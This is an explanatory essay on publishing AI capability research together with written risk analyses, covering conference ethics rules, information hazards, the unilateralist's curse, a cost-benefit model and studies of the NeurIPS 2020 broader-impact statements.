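# Publishing AI capability research together with an analysis of its risks

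## What it means to publish a capability together with its risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers routinely publish trained models, datasets and working code that strangers can use the same day. Some of this work can also help people commit fraud, conduct surveillance or break into computers. Since the late 2010s, some researchers, conferences and companies have held that such work should be published only with a written account of the harm it could do. Biologists and computer-security researchers faced this problem earlier and developed procedures for it. The practice is newer in AI, and people mean quite different things by it.

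A capability publication is a paper, model, dataset or code release that lets others do something they could not do before, or do it more cheaply. Any route to the public counts. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, treats blog posts and open-source code as publication alongside journals and conferences. Lowering the cost matters even when the ability is not new. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers that present agents built to break into computers. Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with little human help. Only one paper reported a previously unknown vulnerability. The rest mostly automated attacks that skilled people already knew, which makes those attacks cheaper and opens them to people without the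 skill.

A risk analysis is a written account of whom a publication could harm, how, how badly, and what could reduce the harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) lists ten factors to consider: the source of the harm, who suffers it, its type, magnitude, likelihood, timing and permanence, whether anyone can limit or reverse it, whether the victims would learn of it and obtain redress, and what the world loses if the work stays unpublished. Partnership on AI advises authors to write about the capability their own work adds and to cite others for dangers common to the whole field, so that every paper on face recognition doesn't repeat the same paragraph about surveillance.

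Pairing is the norm of publishing capability research only together with an analysis of its risks. This definition doesn't specify who reads the analysis or whether anything depends on it.

### Open publication as the default

Publishing a capability together with its risks departs from a strong habit of open sharing in machine learning. According to Crootof, the field's early leaders deliberately created a norm of sharing advances so that others could evaluate them and the field could move forward. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to the backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and to conferences that require code and data. They also note that few laboratories always publish a system that others can simply run, and that the reasons are often practical or commercial.

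Speed matters as much as openness. A preprint is a manuscript that authors put on a public server, most often arXiv, without waiting for peer review. The servers screen for problems such as plagiarism and offensive content, and usually post within days. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 computing academics, nine of whom called preprinting a norm of their community. Interviewees talked about visibility, their careers and the fear that a rival would publish first, and many now post before acceptance, where they used to post after it. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. In computer security, *TopVenues* (2026) matched 2,537 papers from four leading conferences against preprints in arXiv's security category and found preprints for 29.2% of them, posted a median of 154 days before the conference month began.

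Conference rules allow preprints. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not reject a paper because a preprint exists. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for one of the main security conferences, lets authors post preprints during review. Its second round of submissions closed on 5 February 2026, with decisions on 14 May and the conference in August. A preprint with the median lead would have gone public around the end of February, some eleven weeks before the decision. If the conference then rejected the paper on grounds of harm, the text would already be public.

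### One paper published five ways

In a hypothetical paper, four university researchers build an agent on top of a commercial language model. Given a program's source code, the agent looks for flaws, tests its guesses and writes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. In trials, it finds thirty previously unknown flaws in thirty widely used open-source libraries, for a few dollars each. The example is realistic. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a reviewer for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy reports that a "striking majority" of the papers they read used AI to discover unknown vulnerabilities.

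The team now has a manuscript, the agent's code and prompts, a list of flaws and thirty exploits. What happens next depends on how the team pairs the capability research with the analysis of its risks.

| Form of pairing | Who writes the analysis | Who reads it before release | Who can say no | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added paragraph | The four authors | Ordinary reviewers, if any | Nobody, on grounds of harm | Paper, code, prompts, exploits and a paragraph on misuse |
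| Outside review | The authors | Ethics reviewers, who comment | Conference chairs, in extreme cases | Usually the same, perhaps with a fuller discussion |
| Conditional release | The authors, to a set outline | Reviewers and chairs | Reviewers and chairs | The paper, after the maintainers have had their warnings |
| Partial withholding | The authors | Reviewers, or only the authors' colleagues | The authors, or whoever controls access | Paper and measurements, without the exploit-writing code |
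| Official clearance | The authors | A public authority | The authority | Whatever the authority clears |

Some researchers address risk by adding a paragraph to their paper, in which they write that attackers might misuse the agent and that they hope defenders will gain more. Much of the work on hacking agents does little more than this. Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers they audited mentioned the danger of misuse, while 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, meaning a step that lowers the risk to outsiders. They counted disclosing a flaw, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

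Outside review brings in a reader with no stake in the paper. At NeurIPS, a reviewer who suspects a breach of the code of ethics can flag a submission. An ethics committee then comments, the authors respond, and the ordinary reviewers weigh the comments. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. Partnership on AI wants conferences to separate two judgments. Ordinary reviewers can judge how seriously the authors have thought about harm, but people with other expertise should decide whether the harm is too great to publish. They should not rely only on the authors' own list of dangers, because that would give authors a reason to keep the list short.

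Conditional release ties publication to what the authors have found and done. USENIX requires an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, it covers everyone the work may affect, the harms the authors have and have not reduced, and separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. The chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives worked examples of the first step, identifying the affected parties. For the invented paper, these would include the libraries' maintainers, the sites that run the libraries, visitors to those sites, the company whose model drives the agent, and attackers. USENIX also expects researchers to report vulnerabilities to the responsible parties as soon as they find them, and a team that submits its paper first without a convincing reason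 risks rejection. This rule gets warnings to the maintainers of the thirty libraries, but it does much less about the agent itself, which can go on to find a flaw in another program whose maintainers have not been warned.

That gap is the usual reason for withholding something. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release into content, timing and distribution, and the team could adjust each. It could cut the exploit-writing module, withhold the flaw details until patches exist, or use managed access, giving the code only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked. In a real case, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can manipulate AI search engines through public posts. Its risk assessment gives three reasons for publishing: firms already sell such manipulation, the measurements help defenders more than manipulators, and not publishing would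 leave platforms and policymakers without evidence. The paper still withholds the templates for generating the content.

Weak and strong versions don't quite fall on a single scale, because they can differ both in how much the risk analysis changes what is released and in how much power outsiders have over the release. For example, a team that withholds its code without any reviewer asking has changed the release a great deal but given nobody else a say.

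The most extreme arrangement is official clearance, which so far is only a proposal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a rule under which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit results to verification authorities before publication and stop working in public code repositories. This would still count as pairing if the authority let the four researchers' paper appear with its risk analysis, but if it blocked both, the result would be secrecy.

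### Reproducibility checks, human-subject review and secrecy

Conferences already require reproducibility checklists, which cover whether other people can repeat an experiment and are easily mistaken for a risk analysis. Partnership on AI treats reproducibility as a matter of research integrity, separate from the consequences of research for society. In the invented case the two conflict, because a perfect reproducibility score would mean publishing the code, prompts and settings, which an attacker would also want. USENIX rejects even conditionally accepted papers whose authors withhold such artifacts without a satisfactory reason, though it names exploits for unknown flaws as a case where ethical concerns may justify an exception. The four researchers would therefore have to defend the same decision on both ethical and open-science grounds.

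Review of human-subject research protects the people who take part in a study. In the United States, institutional review boards do this, and Partnership on AI notes that they generally consider only risks to participants, not to wider society. The invented paper has no participants, so a board might have nothing to examine, however many people depend on the thirty libraries. USENIX accordingly tells authors that a board's approval does not replace their own ethical analysis. Laboratory precautions can also be mistaken for that analysis. In the audit by Happe and Cito, 91% of papers described measures such as isolating the agent from other machines. Those measures guard against the experiment going wrong, but not against misuse by someone who downloads the agent later.

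Plain secrecy withholds the work without explaining why. Of the 54 papers in the audit, 27 released neither code nor attack prompts, but only four of those 27 cited security or offered restricted access for that reason. The other 23 did not mention availability. Their authors may have been cautious, protective of a product, or short of time, and a reader cannot tell which. Crootof describes a related danger, the "pretext problem", in which a group exaggerates a risk to justify keeping an advantage to itself. She argues that researchers who hold something back should still describe what the system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can challenge the reasons. Publishing a capability together with its risks requires at least that explanation. By contrast, Partnership on AI recounts that American nuclear weapons policy treats some information as "born secret", meaning that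 it is classified by default until a formal evaluation releases it.

### Four levels of downstream behaviour

A risk analysis can be thorough without changing what anyone does. Downstream behaviour is what authors, gatekeepers, other research groups and users do after someone has written a risk analysis. The analysis's effect is the difference between that behaviour and what the same people would have done without it.

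A risk analysis can influence its own authors first. While listing who could be harmed, the four researchers might notice that their scientific claim does not need the exploit-writing module, and delete it. If they had already planned to delete it, the analysis changed nothing. Real data on this effect are hard to interpret for the same reason. Happe and Cito found concrete countermeasures in 23% of the papers that recognised the danger of misuse and in 4% of those that did not, but chance could explain this difference in such a small sample (p = 0.12). The gap was clearer for general defensive advice, such as hardening one's systems. At least that much appeared in 52% of the papers that recognised the danger and in 9% of the others. Even so, careful authors may be more likely both to mention a danger and to act on it.

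Gatekeepers are the reviewers, chairs, editors and managers who decide whether and how work appears. The chairs might accept the hypothetical paper only once the maintainers have received the flaw reports, which would protect people outside the conference. They might also reject it for a reason that protects no one outside the conference, such as a wrongly titled ethics appendix, which USENIX lists as a possible ground for rejection. Both decisions count as downstream behaviour.

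Other research groups may copy a precaution or undo it. After OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI decided against releasing a large version of their own similar model, GROVER, partly because of OpenAI's argument, Crootof reports. But if a rival laboratory publishes an equivalent flaw-finding agent in full a month later, the four researchers' restraint will have delayed public access to such an agent by a month.

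Users are the people who run the published work or act on it. For example, a maintainer might install a patch, a bank might run the agent on its own software, and a criminal might run it on someone else's. Any harm that a risk analysis describes would occur at this level. It is also the hardest of the four levels to observe, because a criminal who gave up because the code wasn't available leaves no record of having tried.

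## Why pairing might reduce harm, and where the argument can fail

The argument for pairing is that people who must write down how their work could hurt others will do something about it, or one of their readers will. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups turned this idea into proposals for computing and AI research.

### Three proposals

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, first posted online in March 2018), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertise the social benefits of their work and leave out the harms. They compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment but ignoring its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Researchers already described the benefits, so reviewers would mostly be insisting that they discuss the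 harms. Initially, researchers would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

The group thought conferences should not reject a paper because of its harm, even if its authors and reviewers agreed it would do more harm than good. But it wanted authors to suggest technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. It favored harsher treatment for grant proposals, because taxpayers would be paying for work likely to hurt them.

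The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) drew on two workshops that the institute held with Partnership on AI in May 2020. It has six recommendations:

- expert panels or benchmarks to help set an acceptable level of risk, with a record of the papers rejected as too dangerous
- extra pages for negative results
- a network of peers who would judge a model by imagining themselves in other people's social positions
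- impact statements at all conferences and journals
- publication of a project's expected results, including its social effects, before the work starts
- peer review whose demands rise with the risk of the paper

The institute also warned that an impact statement written after the fact could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

In 2021, Partnership on AI recommended that individual researchers make it normal to discuss consequences and report more in their papers, including the computing power they used, which indicates what an attacker would need to build something similar. It asked research leaders, such as principal investigators and managers, to review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harms. It asked conferences and journals to assess how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and to set up a separate review of whether a paper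 is too dangerous to publish as it stands.

For any of these proposals to reduce harm, five premises have to hold:

1. Authors can foresee the harms that matter.
2. They write about those harms candidly, even though candour may cost them acceptance.
3. Someone with the power to act reads the analysis.
4. The analysis helps defenders more than it points misusers to an idea.
5. Other groups do not cancel one group's restraint by publishing the same thing.

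### Foreseeing the harm

Researchers know what their system can do and where it fails. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, argue that this puts them in a good position to anticipate applications and technical risks. But how other people use a system also depends on markets, laws and institutions, which few AI researchers have studied.

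Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscientists had to attach a register of risks to a British grant application. The form asked about environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few applicants discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

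Some unforeseen harms could have been foreseen, however. In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) accept that some effects are hard to predict. Self-driving cars, for example, may be more efficient per mile but still raise total emissions because people travel further. But they call many other harms "willfully unforeseen". A proper analysis would have found these harms, but nobody did one because universities promote people for papers and grants, and companies reward them for writing code. The communities that a technology affects can often see its harms easily, but its designers seldom talk to them. Requiring researchers to look for harms addresses this neglect directly.

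Hecht and colleagues add that researchers already make confident predictions about benefits, so they have little basis for citing uncertainty when a reviewer asks about harms. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but it doesn't show that predictions of harm would be accurate. A mistaken forecast of benefits often does little damage, but a missed harm defeats the purpose of the analysis.

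A risk analysis can go wrong by considering a paper in isolation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recall critics who thought GPT-2 useless for automated disinformation because its text was hard to steer. Later models accepted a headline or similar information as input, which began to remove that weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to assess the family of methods that a paper belongs to. This seems to conflict with Partnership on AI's advice to concentrate on what a paper adds, but authors can follow both by describing what their own paper adds and citing a fuller forecast for the whole line of work.

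Authors are probably most reliable about the near-term misuse of a specific tool. The four researchers with the hypothetical flaw-finding agent could recognize, without a sociologist's help, that people who break into computers might want it. Researchers inside a laboratory would find it much harder to see a slow change in how people work or what they trust.

### Writing about it candidly

Authors who foresee a harm may still keep quiet. Partnership on AI says they may fear losing funding, being rejected on ethical grounds, facing public backlash, or going through a long review while a rival publishes first. Readers can't easily tell whether authors concealed a danger or never thought of it. Companies can also write at length about minor problems to draw attention away from risks in their core business. Partnership on AI's rule of thumb that larger contributions call for fuller analysis also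 gives authors a reason to understate their contributions.

The usual answer is to stop punishing authors for what they admit. Partnership on AI's separate review of dangerous papers serves this purpose, and Hecht and colleagues would publish a paper whatever its authors admit. But they also want the profession to judge researchers by the projects they choose. They think someone who keeps choosing antisocial research should find it hard to get a job or promotion, as a plagiarist would. The penalty would then fall on the researcher instead of the paper, and the researcher's own impact statement would be the most convenient evidence.

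Authors can also comply without being candid, by pasting in the same paragraph that everyone else in their subfield uses. Hecht and colleagues expected this and thought that even boilerplate would be better than silence. It may be, as a sign that the profession takes harm seriously. But it does little to prevent harm, because a paragraph that fits every paper gives nobody a reason to treat any particular paper differently. Boilerplate could even do harm. Prunkl and colleagues warn that statements that omit or underestimate risks can give researchers and readers a false sense of security.

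### Reaching someone who can act

Prunkl and colleagues name several groups that could use a good analysis. Other researchers could develop protections, policymakers could legislate before harm occurs, and the public could put pressure on companies. But none of them has to read an analysis at the end of a conference paper. Peer reviewers do, but they are short of time and have power only over the paper.

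They also arrive late, because a project is finished by the time researchers submit a paper, whereas funders and institutional review boards intervene while a plan can still change. Even ordinary mistakes cost more to fix late. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as at the design stage. With dangerous information, late correction may be impossible. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can always release something later but cannot take it back once it is released.

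Even a careful gatekeeper with full authority may not know what to do. In 2015, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, considered a study of internet censorship that had collected data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues take the case to show that review is less effective where a field hasn't agreed on its norms.

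Both the Montreal institute and Partnership on AI respond by moving the analysis to an earlier stage of the research. A laboratory head who hears about a danger when the project is still an idea can easily redirect it, and the researchers have complete control over what they build. But these early readers usually want the paper published as much as anyone does.

### Helping defenders more than misusers

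A list of ways to misuse a technology is useful to people who want to misuse it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of the types it describes are relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without details, since the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable reader. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a powerful possibility that is already public.

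Publishing a risk analysis can create an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has countless options and must search for the best one, and defenders who carefully identify their greatest vulnerabilities do part of that search for them. On this argument, a better analysis is also more dangerous. Partnership on AI accepts that a published discussion could become a "roadmap" for misuse, and suggests that authors could give reviewers the full text and redact parts of the public version.

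Redaction carries its own risk, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Crootof asks researchers who withhold something to give a public explanation, but that explanation also reveals that there is something to find.

Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on the case. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest questions for judging this, which they wrote for research publications in general but which also apply to a risk analysis. The questions about attackers are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply a result but not enough to discover it. The questions about defenders are whether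 the warning tells them something new, how many more people will then work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

A warning adds little if a technology has one obvious misuse, but it is valuable if it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses. An attacker also learns the most from that kind of warning, so whether publishing it reduces harm depends largely on whether a solution exists and can spread.

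Software does well on that test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosure often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

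In their view, much AI misuse is closer to the locks. AI systems imitate people, so they can exploit social habits that nobody knows how to patch. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. That habit is too useful for society to drop easily. Detection software is a limited remedy. GROVER's developers found that after their detector had filtered the output of GROVER, a model that writes fake news, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. A detector for faked voices might need to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag innocent ones.

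Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only effects on security, so a paper that makes misuse worse could still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or the economy.

Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between AI and software is less clear when the AI system itself looks for software flaws. In the hypothetical paper, publishing the thirty flaws after reporting them privately probably favours defence, because maintainers can patch them. The effect of publishing the agent depends on whether maintainers can run it and write patches faster than attackers can write exploits, so the four researchers would need to analyse the two separately. They could also help defenders by putting extra work into defensive tools and releasing those more widely than the rest, as Shevlane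 and Dafoe suggest.

### Restraint when others can publish

Even if the risk analysis leads researchers to withhold something, another group may release it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that withholding such a model was futile.

This can happen even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* groups, each of which could take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous result. The action has a true value *V* to society, which nobody knows. Each group's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. If *V* is negative, a single group will wrongly act with probability 1 − F(−*V*), and the probability that at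 least one of the *N* groups will do so is

1 − F(−*V*)^*N*

If *V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this probability is about 16% for one group, 50% for four and 82% for ten. The problem arises even though no group is selfish or biased on average, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision with the others, discount their own estimate, or defer to a vote or an institution. In one version of the model, where the true values of possible actions average zero, a group should act only if its estimate of an action's value exceeds 0.54 when two groups could act, or 1 when four could. A written risk analysis would help with discussion because it lets groups compare reasons as well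 as conclusions, but the reasons may contain the information whose release is in dispute.

The same calculation applies to vetoes. If any one of several people can block an action, the most pessimistic of them decides, and too many good actions are blocked. A conference that let any single ethics reviewer reject a paper would have this problem.

Some people doubt that the curse does much harm. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that conformity might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest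 that mavericks once offset a strong pressure to conform, and that this pressure is weaker in modern science, where prizes go to whoever is first.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often catch such errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. His worry applies to code released online, because people can download it before it goes through anything like a clinical trial.

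Shevlane and Dafoe reply differently to the claim that someone else will publish anyway. They would have researchers set it aside and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If every group publishes because it expects the others to, no group tries restraint. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, but a group can't use it to estimate how much harm its own restraint will prevent this year. Whittlestone and Ovadya's answer is more useful for that, because they point out that a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives defenders time to prepare. If defenders don't use the time, the delay only postpones the harm.

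### The premises as a product

Each step needs the one before it, so their probabilities multiply. The net benefit of requiring a risk analysis for a paper is roughly

*H* × *d* × *n* × *a* × *s* − *C* − *R*

Here *d* is the chance that a paper is dangerous, and *H* is the harm a dangerous paper would cause without an analysis. For a dangerous paper, *n* is the chance that the authors notice the danger and write it down, *a* is the chance that this leads someone to act who otherwise would not have, and *s* is the share of the harm that the action prevents. *C* is the value of the resources the analysis uses, mostly authors' and reviewers' time, and *R* is the expected harm from drawing misusers' attention to the danger.

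The numbers below are all invented. Let *H* be $10 million and *d* be 10%. Authors foresee 80% of dangers and report 75% of those candidly, so *n* is 60%. A reported danger leads to action half the time, and action prevents 40% of the harm. The analysis costs $2,000 in people's time. Describing a real danger adds 2% to the harm.

| Invented case | *d* | *n* | *a* | *s* | Harm averted | Cost | Harm from attention | Net benefit |
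|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% | $120,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $106,000 |
| Readers rarely act | 10% | 60% | 5% | 40% | $12,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | −$2,000 |
| Authors rarely report the danger | 10% | 6% | 50% | 40% | $12,000 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $8,800 |
| Few papers are dangerous | 0.1% | 60% | 50% | 40% | $1,200 | $2,000 | $120 | −$920 |

In the second row, authors are as perceptive and candid as before, and action is as effective when it happens, but it happens a tenth as often, so the whole benefit disappears. The result would be the same if a rival's release cut the share of harm prevented from 40% to 4%.

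Inaction by readers does more damage than silence from authors, although both reduce the harm averted by 90%. Authors who don't mention a danger also don't advertise it, whereas a good description that nobody acts on informs misusers without helping defenders. A conference that improves its authors' impact statements without making anyone responsible for responding to them could therefore make matters worse.

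The last row supports the view of the Montreal institute and Partnership on AI that requirements should grow with the stakes. When only one paper in a thousand is dangerous, the burden of fully analyzing every paper outweighs the benefit, even if every later step works as well as in the starting case. Asking a short screening question about every paper, and fully analyzing only the few it flags, would avoid most of that burden.

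The formula multiplies the average harm by the average chance of noticing it, which assumes that authors are equally likely to notice large and small harms. The example of the nanoscientists who wrote about laboratory safety but left out risks to society suggests otherwise. If authors tend to miss the largest harms, the formula overstates the benefit.

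## Impact statements written by authors

In February 2020, NeurIPS announced that every paper submitted that year would have to describe its broader impact on society. It was among the first large AI conferences to require this, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). The rule closely resembled one Hecht and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. It lasted one year in that form and produced about 1,900 published statements.

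The 2020 requirement had no control group, although people often call it an experiment. Every author faced the same rule, so nobody can compare the papers with similar ones written without it. The studies below can therefore describe what authors wrote and how they went about it, but not how much the rule changed anyone's research.

### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and asked authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so authors could make it as long as they liked without cutting scientific content.

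NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance. Its answers to their questions linked to Hecht and colleagues' proposal, two blog posts and one paper whose discussion could serve as a model (NeurIPS, 2020). It also supplied wording that authors could use. A theoretical paper could state that it "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, NeurIPS offered a template that covered positive impacts, then negative ones, then what might happen if the system failed.

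Authors could also write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". The exemption for theory is easy to defend, but the one for generality is odd because a general technique can have more harmful uses than a narrow one. A general technique's impact is also harder to write about, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, since one machine-learning method may serve many applications.

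Impact statements had little effect on acceptance, since NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of this section. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers marked the statement as adequate, partly adequate or inadequate. They could flag ethical concerns about the paper itself in a separate question, but had to keep their overall score independent of that flag. The conference could still reject a paper on ethical grounds, for example if its main purpose was to cause injury.

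Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. That was about one in 720 of the more than 9,400 full submissions NeurIPS received that year. Four of the 13 were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset. Other authors had little reason to expect that anyone would ask them for changes.

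### Counting the statements

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. They used software to extract the text, and added each paper's subject area and its authors' institutions. To find the authors who had opted out, they assumed that statements over 60 words were real attempts and read the 361 shorter ones by hand.

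The statements had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138. The shortest had two words, and the longest, from the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had 4,337. About 10% of papers opted out, and the rate depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
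| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The opt-out rate depends partly on judgment, because some authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real applications. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 ambiguous cases and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of these cases and about 11% if they had counted them all. Either way, most authors wrote a statement, including three-quarters of those working on theory, who had explicit permission not to.

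The differences within applied work are more troubling. Impact statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the mean for the whole conference, while those in natural language processing papers averaged 223, even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Computer vision includes face recognition. Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, had stopped working in the field because he feared how people would use it. VentureBeat reported that, during the argument over the new rule, he said almost no face-recognition research would be published if researchers took broader impacts seriously.

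Ashurst and colleagues also tested whether authors dwelt on the benefits by counting synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", excluding negated words. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive", 3.6 of "negative", 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". They acknowledge that this measure is crude. It misses benefits described without a synonym of "positive", such as a statement that a method could help hospitals, and technical phrases such as "false negative" could distort the counts.

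Their list of frequent words gives some idea of which harms authors had in mind. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "fairness" 243, "malicious" 113 and "surveillance" 79. Even if each use of "malicious" was in a different statement, only 6% of the statements contained it. This is weak evidence that deliberate misuse was not the first thing most authors thought of, since some may have written "misuse" or "attackers" instead.

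These counts don't measure the quality of a statement. Suppose the four researchers with the flaw-finding agent had submitted to NeurIPS in 2020. They could have written 200 words on fairness and the energy used in training, never mentioned break-ins, and come out above average. A single sentence saying that they would withhold the exploits until maintainers had patched the flaws would have been more useful, but it would have looked perfunctory in the data. The length of a statement may also reflect the guidance, since NeurIPS recommended a model discussion of 191 words and many authors may have taken that as the expected length. The dataset also covers only accepted papers, which leaves out roughly four-fifths of submissions.

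### Reading the statements

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 impact statements and sorted what they found into themes. They looked at how specific the statements' authors were about a consequence, how certain those authors sounded, whom they described as affected, and whom they asked to reduce the harm.

These qualities matter more than length for anyone who might act on a statement. "Attackers could misuse this agent" is true of the hypothetical paper but doesn't help a reader decide what to do. A reader could act on a more specific statement, such as that small open-source projects are most exposed, because they have few people to write patches, and that the companies relying on them should pay for that work. It would also help to separate measurements, such as the cost of finding each flaw, from guesses, such as how soon criminals would build a similar tool.

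Jessica Hullman, who worked on the study, recalled in a 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, that many statements were "fairly vacuous" because they used words such as privacy or fairness without engaging with existing research on either. Some authors left out negative effects, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed only how their work would benefit their own technical field.

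Ashurst and colleagues report that the most common subjects were bias (24% of the sample), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment and interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings) each came up in 10%, and effects on workers in 6%. Machine-learning researchers already had their own literature on the most common subjects, whereas effects on workers are harder to study from inside a laboratory. This fits the earlier worry that authors describe the harms they know how to measure.

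The shortest and longest statements differed greatly in depth. The full statement in Joong-Ho Won's paper on a mathematical operation used in optimization was "Not applicable", which may well have been correct. The GPT-3 paper discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and Ashurst and colleagues note that some of its authors had contributed mainly by analysing those questions.

A two-word statement is a bigger problem when the paper has foreseeable uses. Finding those cases requires reading each paper alongside its statement, not just counting opt-outs.

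### How authors went about it

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). They posted an anonymous questionnaire on social media, email lists and research chat groups. Fifty people answered, most of them academics, and 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

The great majority of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. If every submission's statement took one to two hours, the total for the conference was 9,400 to 18,800 hours, or roughly five to ten years of one person's full-time work. Although that total is large, the time per paper was very short compared with the months a research project usually takes.

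More than three-quarters of respondents who submitted believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate, perhaps because they assumed that almost any statement would pass.

Respondents' attitudes varied widely. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another described the statement as one more burden on overworked researchers. Several felt unqualified to judge effects on society. But some supporters valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one said that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right framing for the requirement by 56% to 44%. When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples.

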